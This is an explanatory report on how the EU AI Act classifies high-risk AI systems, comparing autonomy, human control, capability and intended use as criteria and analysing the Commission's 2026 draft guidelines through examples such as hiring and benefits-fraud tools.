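# Human control, autonomy and the regulation of high-risk AI

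## What does it mean to regulate AI by human control, autonomy or capability?

A high-risk AI system is one that a law subjects to strict duties because of the harm it could do. Legislators must decide which systems belong in that class and what the organisations behind them must do. They could consider how much control people keep over a system, how far it acts on its own, how much it can do, or what people use it for.

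The choice affects people who may never see the system. Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants, or a hospital's software sorts patients by urgency, and a member of staff makes each final decision. A law that covers only machines that decide alone does not protect these applicants and patients. A law based on what the software is used for does, but it may also put the makers of fairly harmless recruitment and medical tools through the same procedures. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says on its page *AI Act* that rules are needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a particular result, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant or a benefits claimant was unfairly disadvantaged.

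The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. It mainly binds providers, which develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use the system in their work. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and places few duties or none on most other systems. Providers may sell high-risk systems, and deployers may use them, under conditions. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), these include a conformity assessment (a demonstration that the system meets the Act's requirements), human oversight and extensive technical documentation, all before the system reaches the market. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. EU legislators postponed them to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI in products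 that already fall under EU product rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

### The basic terms

In this debate, autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human involvement. It differs from personal autonomy, which is a person's ability to direct their own life. Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone lets it act unsupervised.

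Autonomy and capability can vary separately. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers choose how much autonomy to give a system of fixed capability. They focus on AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or email. An agent may do very well on capability tests and still have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also describe the reverse case of an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs continuously in the background and processes large volumes of sums unsupervised.

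Other authors do not separate autonomy from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which makes it a capability. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett classes the ability to make automated decisions as a capability in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019). Recital 12 of the AI Act explains autonomy as both some independence from human involvement and "capabilities to operate without human intervention". A claim that autonomous systems are dangerous may therefore be about systems that could act alone or about systems that somebody has set up to act alone. Autonomy is distinct from capability only in the second sense.

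Human oversight is an arrangement for supervising a system, while human control is people's actual power to determine what the system does. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Oversight is meant to secure control, but it can fail to. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, which provided some formal oversight but very little control because, as the EDPS points out, it had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

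Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Intended purpose therefore depends on what a company writes about its product, and not only on how the product works. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish it from a system's internal objectives. For example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department carry out certain tasks. The same software could have a different intended purpose in the personnel office.

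### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions of human control use a metaphor from engineering, the "human in the loop". *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traced the phrase to work on control systems in the 1950s, and the first distinct published use they found was in a 1958 report of the US Naval Research Laboratory. The early writers were trying to make missile fire control more precise. They treated the human operator as a component of the control loop that engineers should simplify and, where feasible, replace. They also considered having a person monitor the machine for safety, but this was secondary. Later writers used the phrase for people who train an algorithm, for people trained by a simulation, and sometimes for any human involvement at all.

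*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws the distinction more exactly, in terms of cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs to its end by default, but the person can prevent, change or override the result. For example, one bank's software might freeze a suspicious account only once a clerk approves, while another's freezes it after ten minutes unless a clerk objects. If neither clerk responds, the first account stays open and the second is frozen. People are out of the loop when a system operates without direct human input or intervention.

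Two consequences of this definition matter for law. First, a compulsory sign-off always puts a person in the loop, even when signing has become routine, though Baum and Laux add that approving everything without real judgment does not make someone an overseer. Second, one person can stand in several positions towards the same machine. In their example, a car needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to intervene. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on which of the car's decisions is being considered.

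Official usage is looser. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by an expert group that advised the Commission, lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches as ways to achieve oversight. Anderson and Fort report that the group defines a human in the loop as someone able to intervene in every decision cycle. But in Baum and Laux's scheme, someone who can intervene but doesn't have to is on the loop. "In command" is broader still and covers the power to decide when and how to use the system. A promise to keep a human in the loop may therefore mean that nothing happens without a person's approval, or only that a person could step in.

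### Two invented systems

A greenhouse controller, for example, might learn from several seasons of data and then open the vents, run the heating and water the tomatoes day and night. The grower sets it up in spring and does not approve or watch what it does. Its autonomy is high, with people out of the loop for practically every action, but if it goes wrong, the grower loses a crop.

A benefits office might use software to score claimants for likely fraud. Above a certain score, the software recommends that the office suspend payment. Nothing happens until an official signs, so the official is in the loop and the process as a whole has low autonomy. But the official has dozens of files to clear by the evening, sees a number and a recommendation, and usually signs. If the score is wrong, a family may be unable to pay its rent.

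The EDPS describes a similar real case. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS argues that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes effectively automated. This results from automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output.

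The two invented examples show only that a system can pose little threat even though it acts alone, or a serious threat even though a person must sign off on its decisions. Autonomy may still add to the danger when the use stays the same. If the benefits office dropped the signature and let the software suspend payments by itself, the occasional mistake that an attentive official now catches would go through.

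### The four candidates

The two systems look different depending on which feature a regulator examines.

| Criterion | Greenhouse controller | Benefits-fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Nobody approves or watches individual actions | An official must sign, perhaps without real scrutiny |
| Autonomy | High | Low for the process as a whole |
| Capability | Narrow: heat, air and water in one building | Narrow: a score and a recommendation |
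| Use | Growing tomatoes | Suspending a public benefit |

Human control and autonomy are closely related, and a system that runs without any human involvement is both autonomous and outside human control. The two criteria give different results in cases like the fraud score, where a person is formally necessary but may have very little influence on the outcome. Capability does not distinguish these two systems, though it would distinguish either of them from a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many different systems.

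Schuett compared some of these options as legal definitions. In Schuett's view, a good definition should cover all the systems that need regulation and no others. It should also be precise, understandable, practicable and able to survive technical change. Definitions based on capabilities do well on precision and technical change, but they cover too much. An industrial robot and a vending machine, for example, can both physically manipulate their surroundings, but their risks are very different. Uses are easy to define and can follow the risk more closely, but systems in the same field of use do not all pose the same risks, and new uses will keep appearing. Schuett preferred to combine several elements, including the technique developers use to build a system.

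The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes a framework for classifying AI systems, also combines several features. Its example of a credit-scoring system lists a medium level of autonomy, with a human on the loop, alongside the sector, the effect on human rights and the fact that people cannot opt out (OECD, 2022). The framework only has to describe such features, whereas a law also has to attach consequences to them.

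### Three jobs for a criterion

Those consequences come in three kinds. A criterion can determine whether a law applies to a system at all (scope), whether a system within that scope is high-risk (classification), or how strict the duties are for a high-risk system.

Autonomy helps determine which systems the AI Act covers. Article 3 defines an AI system in part as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and the amendment of July 2026 kept these words, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. The European Commission regards autonomy as a necessary condition, but a system needs little of it. Software that needs a person to enter every input still meets the condition if it generates the output by itself. The condition excludes only systems that work solely under full manual control. The greenhouse controller and the fraud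 score both easily meet it.

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the Act either because it is part of a product that certain EU safety laws cover or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas such as employment, credit and policing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that an AI agent's classification depends on its domain of application, not its architecture. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 likewise say that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or area of use, and so, in the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, it has no effect on classification. Classification matters because most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out.

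A system's level of autonomy also matters for the duties themselves. The European Commission calls it an important consideration when a provider designs oversight and other measures against risk. Human control is itself one of the duties, since Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

Calling autonomy or human control the "central criterion" can therefore mean at least three things. In the fraud-score example, if the official's signature settled scope, the law would not cover the software at all. If it settled classification, the law would still cover the software, but the strict duties would not apply. If it affected only strictness, every high-risk duty would still apply, and the provider might have to focus on helping officials question a score instead of on building an automatic stop. The greenhouse controller would become high-risk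 only under a law that used autonomy for classification.

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up these jobs. Evidence that unsupervised systems need stronger safeguards bears on how strict the duties should be, but it does not by itself show that a supervised system belongs outside the high-risk class. Someone who wants a system's use to determine its class can also consistently want the duties to grow with autonomy. A law could also become circular. If having a human overseer took a system out of the high-risk class, and the law required every high-risk system to have one, a provider would leave the class by complying with the law. Drafters can avoid this by distinguishing the person who makes the decision from the person who oversees the system, but someone then has to check which role an official working through a pile of files actually plays.

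## What test of high risk did the European Commission propose?

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed classifying AI systems as high-risk according to their use. Six months earlier, the European Parliament had voted for a definition that gave autonomy a much larger role. Negotiators later added autonomy to other parts of the AI Act, where it had less effect.

### Parliament's definition

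In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution that asked the Commission to propose a law on who must pay when an AI system causes harm, and attached a draft. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

The draft defined high risk as "a significant potential in an autonomously operating AI-system to cause harm or damage". The harm also had to be random and go beyond what people can reasonably expect. Four factors determined whether the potential was significant: the severity of the possible harm, its likelihood, the manner and context of use, and the "degree of autonomy of decision-making". A system therefore had to operate autonomously to be high-risk at all, and its degree of autonomy then helped determine whether its potential for harm was significant.

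"Random" meant that when such a system starts to operate, nobody knows who most of the people at risk are, for example because they happen to be crossing a public square or living next door. Parliament contrasted these people with surgical patients and with customers at a sales demonstration in a small shop, who have usually agreed to the system's use. A delivery robot on a pavement fits this description well, but a benefits-fraud score fits it badly, since the office has every claimant's name on file and an official signs each suspension. Parliament expected few systems to qualify, describing the technology as "still very rare" because it presupposes a high degree of autonomous decision-making.

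Parliament also defined an "autonomous" system as one that interprets input and uses pre-determined instructions "without being limited to such instructions". This definition concerns how the software works, so software that has learned patterns nobody wrote down might meet it even if a clerk approves every output. The "degree of autonomy of decision-making" seems closer to the ordinary sense of acting without people. Courts would have had to work out how that phrase and the definition fit together.

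Parliament worried about autonomy mainly because of liability law, under which a victim normally has to prove that somebody was at fault. If nobody can trace what the software did to a human decision, the victim may be unable to prove this, and the operator may argue that the accident was outside its control. Parliament therefore proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, who would have had to pay even without fault and to carry insurance. The limit was €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or serious immaterial harm with a verifiable economic loss. Operators of other systems could have avoided paying by proving that they were not at fault, but not by blaming the system's autonomous behaviour.

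This is a good argument for making compensation easier to get. It does not show that autonomous systems cause more harm than supervised ones, and a law on safety before sale would need evidence of that. Parliament assumed that they do, writing that high-risk systems acting autonomously endanger the public "to a much higher degree".

Even under Parliament's draft, operators would not have had to measure autonomy themselves. Officials would have considered it when writing an annex that listed every high-risk type of system and the critical sectors in which operators use them. The Commission would have reviewed the annex at least every six months.

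### Sector and use in the White Paper

In its White Paper of February 2020, eight months before Parliament's vote, the European Commission suggested a different test. An AI application would be high-risk if it met both of two conditions. It had to belong to a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, including border control and social security. Its use within that sector also had to make significant risks likely. The second condition would exclude harmless software in those sectors. The Commission's example was a hospital's appointment system, since a fault in it will not normally put anyone in serious danger.

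Regulators could judge a particular use by its effects on people. The Commission mentioned injury, death, significant damage, effects on legal rights, and effects that people cannot reasonably avoid. It also proposed two exceptions to the sector condition. Recruitment tools and other systems that affect workers' rights would always be high-risk, as would remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as their faces. The first exception shows a weakness in the test, because employers recruit in every sector and a list of dangerous sectors would miss most of them.

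Autonomy was not part of either condition, although the Commission had considered it. Its 2018 definition described AI systems as acting "with some degree of autonomy". The White Paper also summarised a Commission report on safety and liability, which concluded that autonomous behaviour might change a product so much during its life that it would need a new risk assessment. A footnote distinguished between medical systems that inform a doctor, systems that inform the patient directly, and systems that themselves perform medical tasks on the patient. The Commission said that these raised different safety and legal questions, which it was still examining.

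The White Paper listed human oversight among the requirements the law could impose on an application that was already high-risk. The others covered training data, record-keeping, information, and robustness and accuracy, along with special rules for uses such as biometric identification.

### The 2021 proposal

The Commission's 2021 proposal kept the focus on use but dropped the two-step test. The law would cover systems based partly on how developers had built them. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a Council working paper, reproduces Article 3(1), which began with "software that is developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches" in Annex I, including machine learning. The software also had to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The Commission could update the list of techniques as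 technology changed.

Article 3(1) did not mention autonomy. Recital 6 said that developers can design AI systems "to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but recitals explain a law without imposing duties.

Article 6 of the European Commission's proposal already had the final Act's two routes into the high-risk class, through EU product safety laws and through Annex III. The product safety route covered products and their safety components only if those laws required an outside body to check the product before sale. Article 6 had no exception for systems whose output a person confirms. The exemption for certain minor tasks, now in Article 6(3), came later.

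The Commission could add further uses to Annex III under Article 7, if they fell within the annex's eight areas and posed a risk at least as great as the uses already there. To compare the risks, it had to consider eight criteria:

- the system's intended purpose
- how widely people use it or are likely to use it
- whether it has already caused harm or serious concern
- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect
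- how far people depend on the outcome and whether they can opt out
- whether they are in a vulnerable position towards the user
- how easily somebody can reverse the outcome
- whether existing EU law already prevents or remedies the harm

Many of the Commission's criteria resemble the considerations in Parliament's resolution, which also included severity, the number of people affected, reversibility and whether people can avoid the effects. However, the Commission did not include the degree of autonomy.

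Article 14 of the proposal covered human oversight and was one of seven articles setting requirements for high-risk systems. The others covered risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider had to meet all seven requirements, so good oversight could not take a system out of the high-risk class or make up for poor data.

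### How autonomy entered the text

Negotiations lasted more than two years. In October 2021 the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, asked for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 member states responded. By May 2023 two committees of the European Parliament had *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023), and the law firm Schoenherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024) reproduces a final draft dated 21 January 2024. By the end, negotiators had added autonomy to three provisions that did not mention it in 2021.

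| Provision | 2021 proposal | Final Act | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1): definition of an AI system | Software built with listed techniques | A machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers how to generate outputs | Whether the Act covers a system |
| Article 7(2): criteria for changes to Annex III | Eight criteria, none about autonomy | Also how far the system acts autonomously and whether a person can override it | Which uses the Commission adds to the high-risk list or removes from it |
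| Article 14(3): types of oversight measure | Measures that the provider builds in, or that it identifies for the user to carry out | The same two types, in proportion to risks, level of autonomy and context of use | How demanding the oversight duty is |

Legislators moved a phrase from a recital into the definition in Article 3(1). They also removed the list of techniques, so the definition now depends more on what a system does than on how developers built it.

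The change to Article 7(2) is the closest the Act comes to Parliament's 2020 idea. Algolia's *Article 7*, an intermediate version, labels the new criterion "(bb)", which shows that negotiators inserted it after the original point (b). In the final text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, it is point (d). The Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override "a decision or recommendations that may lead to potential harm". Because the criterion mentions recommendations, it also applies to software that only advises.

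However, point (d) matters only when the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III or removing one. A provider checking whether its product is already on the list has no reason to consult it. Autonomy is also one criterion among many, and a new use must still fall within the annex's areas. The Commission could not use this power to add a greenhouse controller, however independently it runs, because none of those areas covers growing crops. The wording also refers to the possibility of an override, and it leaves open how much weight the Commission should give to the fact that an overworked benefits official, for example, can override a system but rarely does.

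Article 14(3) affects far more systems, because it applies to all high-risk systems. The 2021 version set out two types of oversight measure, although Article 14(4) allowed some adjustment "as appropriate to the circumstances". The final version requires the measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Suppose one credit-scoring tool recommends a decision to a bank clerk and another rejects applicants by itself. Both are high-risk because of what the bank uses them for, but the second tool's provider would generally have to do more to make human oversight effective.

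### A threshold that nearly everything passes

The new definition made autonomy a condition for the whole Act to apply, though a very weak one. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, any system with "some reasonable degree of independence of actions" meets it.

This test rarely separates dangerous systems from harmless ones. The Commission's examples of AI systems include an email spam filter and software that helps to diagnose patients from medical images. Both generate their outputs without a person specifying them, so both are autonomous enough to pass. But a mistake by the spam filter might hide a newsletter, while a mistake by the diagnostic software might delay somebody's cancer treatment. The Commission accepts that the definition does not identify the dangerous systems, since it expects the "vast majority" of systems that meet it to face no requirements under the Act.

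Autonomy does little even to distinguish AI from ordinary software. The Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", and it excludes most of its examples of software outside the definition because of their limited ability to infer. One is a chess program that evaluates positions with fixed, hand-written methods. It chooses its moves without help, which most people would call autonomous, but it does not learn from data. Other examples include a spreadsheet without AI functions and a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's.

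A harmful system can also run entirely on its own and still fall outside the AI Act. For example, a benefits office might write a table of points for suspicious behaviour and have a simple program suspend payments to anyone whose points exceed a certain total. The Act would probably not cover this program, because Recital 12 excludes software that follows rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Families could lose their income without any official looking at their case, though other laws might protect them.

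In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, lawyers at Linklaters found the guidelines' test of autonomy hard to understand because most computer programs run automatically once written. For example, they wrote their article in Word without Microsoft having to intervene. They also thought that the word "autonomy" came from philosophy and had no clear technical meaning. But they doubted that this would matter much in practice, since the Act's main duties apply to a few narrow categories where the sophisticated technology will often clearly be AI. That is plausible for a system that reads medical scans, but less reassuring for public benefits, where a fairly simple program can do a lot of damage.

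A higher threshold would have created a worse problem. If the Act covered only highly autonomous systems, software that makes recommendations would escape all of it, including the ban on social scoring. The Commission gives the example of a recruitment system that recommends a candidate for a person to evaluate, and points out that recommendations become decisions if somebody applies them automatically. An employer could therefore bring the same software under the Act, or take it out again, after buying it, just by changing how its staff work. With a low threshold, the software is an AI system either way.

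### Why the Commission chose use

The final design treats that recruitment system as high-risk because of what employers use it for. If an employer stops reviewing its recommendations, the system is still high-risk, but its greater autonomy becomes relevant to the oversight it needs.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the 2021 proposal, gives consistency with existing product safety law as one of several reasons for classifying systems by intended purpose. Intended purpose suits such law because the provider can state it before sale, whereas autonomy partly depends on what customers do afterwards. The Commission added that the class would depend on "the specific purpose and modalities" of use as well as on the system's function. "Modalities" could cover how far a system acts alone, but Article 6 of the proposal did not make that a separate test.

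Another reason was cost. The Commission compared several options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. It chose strict duties for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, because this would protect people's rights and safety while keeping compliance costs low. It also wanted legal certainty, and a list of uses gives providers something definite to check. The Commission limited Annex III to systems whose risks had already appeared or were likely to appear soon, and gave itself the power to add more.

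These are strong arguments against regulating all AI equally, but weaker ones against using autonomy as a criterion. Parliament's draft also had a short list that the Commission could update, and autonomy would have helped to decide what went on it. Only the comparison with product safety law clearly favours using purpose instead. Even so, the Commission's memorandum names "autonomous behaviour", along with opacity, complexity and dependence on data, as a characteristic of AI that can damage fundamental rights.

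Most respondents to the Commission's consultation on the White Paper supported a risk-based approach. The consultation drew 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from businesses and their associations. Several respondents warned about overregulation and conflicting obligations, and most of those who discussed the definition of AI wanted it to be narrow and precise. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the assessment behind the proposal a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. It approved the assessment in March 2021, only after substantial revision.

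In *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the German think tank cep welcomed limiting mandatory rules to high-risk applications but found the definition of high risk too imprecise for companies to tell when a risk would count as "significant". Annex III partly resolved this objection, because a provider could look for its system's use in the list instead of estimating the risk itself.

*An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* (2020), from the Irish think tank IIEA, raises concerns about AI that makes emergency decisions in hospitals or self-driving cars, where people may come to harm whatever the system does. The Commission's White Paper had no framework for judging such systems, and the IIEA feared that hospitals and carmakers would therefore be slow to adopt technology that might be safer than the people it replaces. If some machines are safer, a rule that treats more autonomy as more risk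 would sometimes penalise the safer option. A list of uses avoids that problem, but it does not reward the safer option either, because it puts safe and dangerous systems with the same purpose in the same class.

Complaints about clarity continued after the Act became law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component because legislators thought that providers could not tell which systems it covered and that it might make too many of them high-risk. According to recital 7, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if it is intended only for automation, convenience or better performance. Software that shuts off the gas in an oven when it detects a leak would have a safety function, but software that chooses the baking time would not. The provider's stated purpose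 has thus become more important for AI in products.

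## Does a human decision-maker take a system out of the EU's high-risk class?

A human decision-maker usually does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Under the AI Act, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether a recruiter or the software makes the final choice. The recruiter's role matters only as evidence for a provider's claim that its software performs a minor task and does not shape the decision.

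### Two routes into the class

Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes into the high-risk class (European Commission, *Article 6*). The product safety route, in Article 6(1), applies only if EU safety laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The other route, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment tasks such as placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates.

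Neither route depends on who makes the final decision. The Article 6(3) exemption applies only to Annex III systems, so the maker of the surgical software could not use it, however minor the software's task.

The Act required the Commission to explain these rules, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, more than three months late. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were also still provisional in September 2026, when the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page listed formal adoption as a later step. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by a network of democracy organisations, gave the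 end of the year as the adoption date, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

### What a person's involvement can prove

In paragraph 70 of the draft's part on Annex III, the Commission calls a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls under the annex. Human involvement therefore does not affect classification, though systems already classed as high-risk must have human oversight. The law firm Freshfields called this one of the draft's most significant clarifications.

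Under paragraph 71, the type and degree of human involvement may help to show that a system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system only improves work a person has already finished. But a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

One of the Commission's examples is software that writes job descriptions. The software is exempt if a recruiter has already settled the tasks, qualifications and skills, and it only turns them into text. It is high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself from a rough description of the post. A recruiter might approve the final text in both cases, but in the exempt case a person has already made the choices that affect who can get the job.

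### The four exempt tasks

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions, rather than estimate that risk from scratch. The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

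A narrow procedural task changes the form or arrangement of information without judging it. Examples include detecting duplicate documents, converting scans into text, and sorting school applications by the grade each pupil wants to enter. Software that scores documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task.

Software may also improve work that a person has completed, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished report. It must not produce a substantially different result or change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. The Commission points out that legislators deliberately wrote "improve" instead of "review".

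The condition on decision-making patterns allows software more influence. For example, software might compare a teacher's completed grades with earlier ones and flag any that look out of line, which might lead someone to change a grade. Human review is essential, and the Commission wants it to be "meaningful and comprehensive" and to consider what the original assessor considered. It also expects the software to give information about each discrepancy it flags. The exemption depends on the quality of the human review, but the provider must claim it before any customer has carried one out.

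A preparatory task comes before the assessment and has very little effect on it. Software performs such a task when it shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance, but not when it recommends what to do about a particular claimant. The Commission regards such a recommendation as decisive, apparently even if the official is free to reject it.

All four conditions are based on the idea of "materially influencing" a decision. Recital 53 of the Act explains this as having an impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision, "whether human or automated". The test therefore depends on what the output contributes to the decision, regardless of who acts on it. In explaining the test, the Commission sets no numerical threshold, for example for how often staff depart from a recommendation.

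The Commission also leaves it unclear whether a system stays high-risk if it fits the wording of a condition but still sways decisions. It says providers need no separate risk assessment beyond the four conditions, but must read those conditions in light of the material-influence test. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the digital-rights group CDT Europe asked the Commission to keep systems that still sway decisions in the high-risk class. That seems the better reading, since the conditions are meant to identify systems that lack this influence.

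### Profiling and linked systems

A provider can never exempt a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting how well someone would do a job is profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be.

The rule can apply to staff as well as to applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, software checks whether hiring decisions depart from a company's past practice. This could meet the condition on decision-making patterns, but the software is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A similar audit that uses only anonymised records is exempt.

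Providers might try to avoid the high-risk class by dividing a system into parts that each look harmless. Under paragraph 75, the parts count as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission applies the same rule to agentic systems if their AI agents' linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A part that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption when the parts are treated as one high-risk system. A procedural part linked to a high-risk system can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure outputs that materially influence an individual case.

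### A hiring tool in four versions

Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the employer wants to interview 20 of them. A software company offers four versions of a hiring tool.

| Version | What the software does | What the recruiter does | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converter | Turns CVs into plain text | Reads and compares the applications | No: the task is procedural or preparatory |
| Ranker | Scores applicants and lists them in order | Chooses whom to interview | Yes: it evaluates candidates |
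| Rejecter | Scores applicants and turns down all but 20 | Interviews the remaining 20 | Yes: it evaluates and filters candidates |
| Team of agents | One agent extracts skills, another compares them with the advertisement, and a third compiles the ranking | Chooses whom to interview | Yes: the agents count as one system |

The converter is exempt as long as it does not evaluate anything. The Commission gives similar examples, such as software that converts file formats and software that organises CVs in a searchable database. It describes the database software's task as narrow and procedural but cites the legal provision on preparatory tasks. This looks like a slip, but it does not change the result, because a procedural task that comes before the assessment can meet both conditions.

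The ranker is high-risk even though a recruiter makes every choice. The Commission's closest example is a tool that gives recruiters scores or a "top 5" list, which they can override but which is still a primary input to their decision. In the invented case, a recruiter who has time for only 30 files will never open the file of the applicant in 310th place, so the result is much the same as if the software had rejected that applicant. The ranker also profiles people, since it judges their suitability from personal data, and that alone would rule out an exemption.

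A system that automatically rejects applicants takes away the recruiter's chance to look further down the list. This makes it more autonomous than a system that only ranks them, which matters for its oversight duties. But both systems are high-risk because both are meant to evaluate and filter applicants. According to the Commission, an evaluation counts if it "appreciably influences" the hiring decision, even if it does not determine who gets the job. The Commission takes the same approach to software for deciding on existing workers' terms of work, which is high-risk whether it decides alone or a manager formally decides but relies on it significantly.

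Splitting up the ranking does not help the provider either. The agent that extracts skills is part of a system that ranks people, even though it might look like the converter.

The answer is less certain if an employer buys the converter from one company and the ranker from another. The ranker is high-risk either way. The converter is a separate product, which favours an exemption. But it supplies the text that the ranker scores, which could count against an exemption on a strict reading of the Commission's wording. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how companies along the supply chain share responsibility, and these may settle the question.

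The difference between exempt and high-risk tools can also be small. The searchable CV database is exempt, but a sourcing tool that shortlists people who match a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, is high-risk. A recruiter who searches the database for people with five years' experience may get a very similar list. The Commission presumably distinguishes retrieving files from selecting people, but its examples do not show exactly where retrieval becomes selection.

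Classification also depends on who uses the tool. Software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker falls outside the recruitment entry if the jobseeker runs it and nobody else sees the results. But an employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, partly because caseworkers may rely heavily on it. The Commission reasons that the jobseeker's own tool operates outside the recruitment process. In effect, though, control by the person whose prospects are at stake affects classification, unlike control by the recruiter.

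### Nominal reviewers and honest descriptions

If a recruiter's approval took the ranker out of the class, its provider could avoid the strict duties by telling customers to have somebody click "approve". The Commission's approach removes that incentive. A provider can still take its product out of the class by redesigning it so that recruiters evaluate candidates themselves, but that change gives people back a real part of the decision.

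The Commission clearly took nominal human review into account. One of its examples is software that runs background checks on applicants and sorts them into low, medium and high risk. Human review is formally part of the process, but employers with many applicants may exclude the "high risk" ones before anyone opens their files. CDT Europe still thought some of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class, and it wanted more emphasis on automation bias. One such example may be the exempt tool that checks whether a lawyer's bar membership is genuine and refers problems to staff. However, the task alone can justify that exemption, since the tool only confirms a fact.

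A bigger weakness is that the provider describes its own product and decides whether an exemption applies. It must record its reasons before sale and register the exempt system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the record, reassess the system, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. These checks make exempt systems fairly easy to find. But the duty to document and register applies only to systems that Annex III covers. If a provider decides its product is outside the annex, perhaps because it calls a ranking tool a "productivity assistant", it does not have to register the product, and the authorities would have to discover it some other way.

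CDT Europe opposed suggestions to exclude from Annex III systems based on linear or logistic regression, which are fairly simple statistical methods, because it was concerned that this could create another gap. A company could build the ranker with such a method, and the applicant in 310th place would be no better off than if it had used a more complex one.

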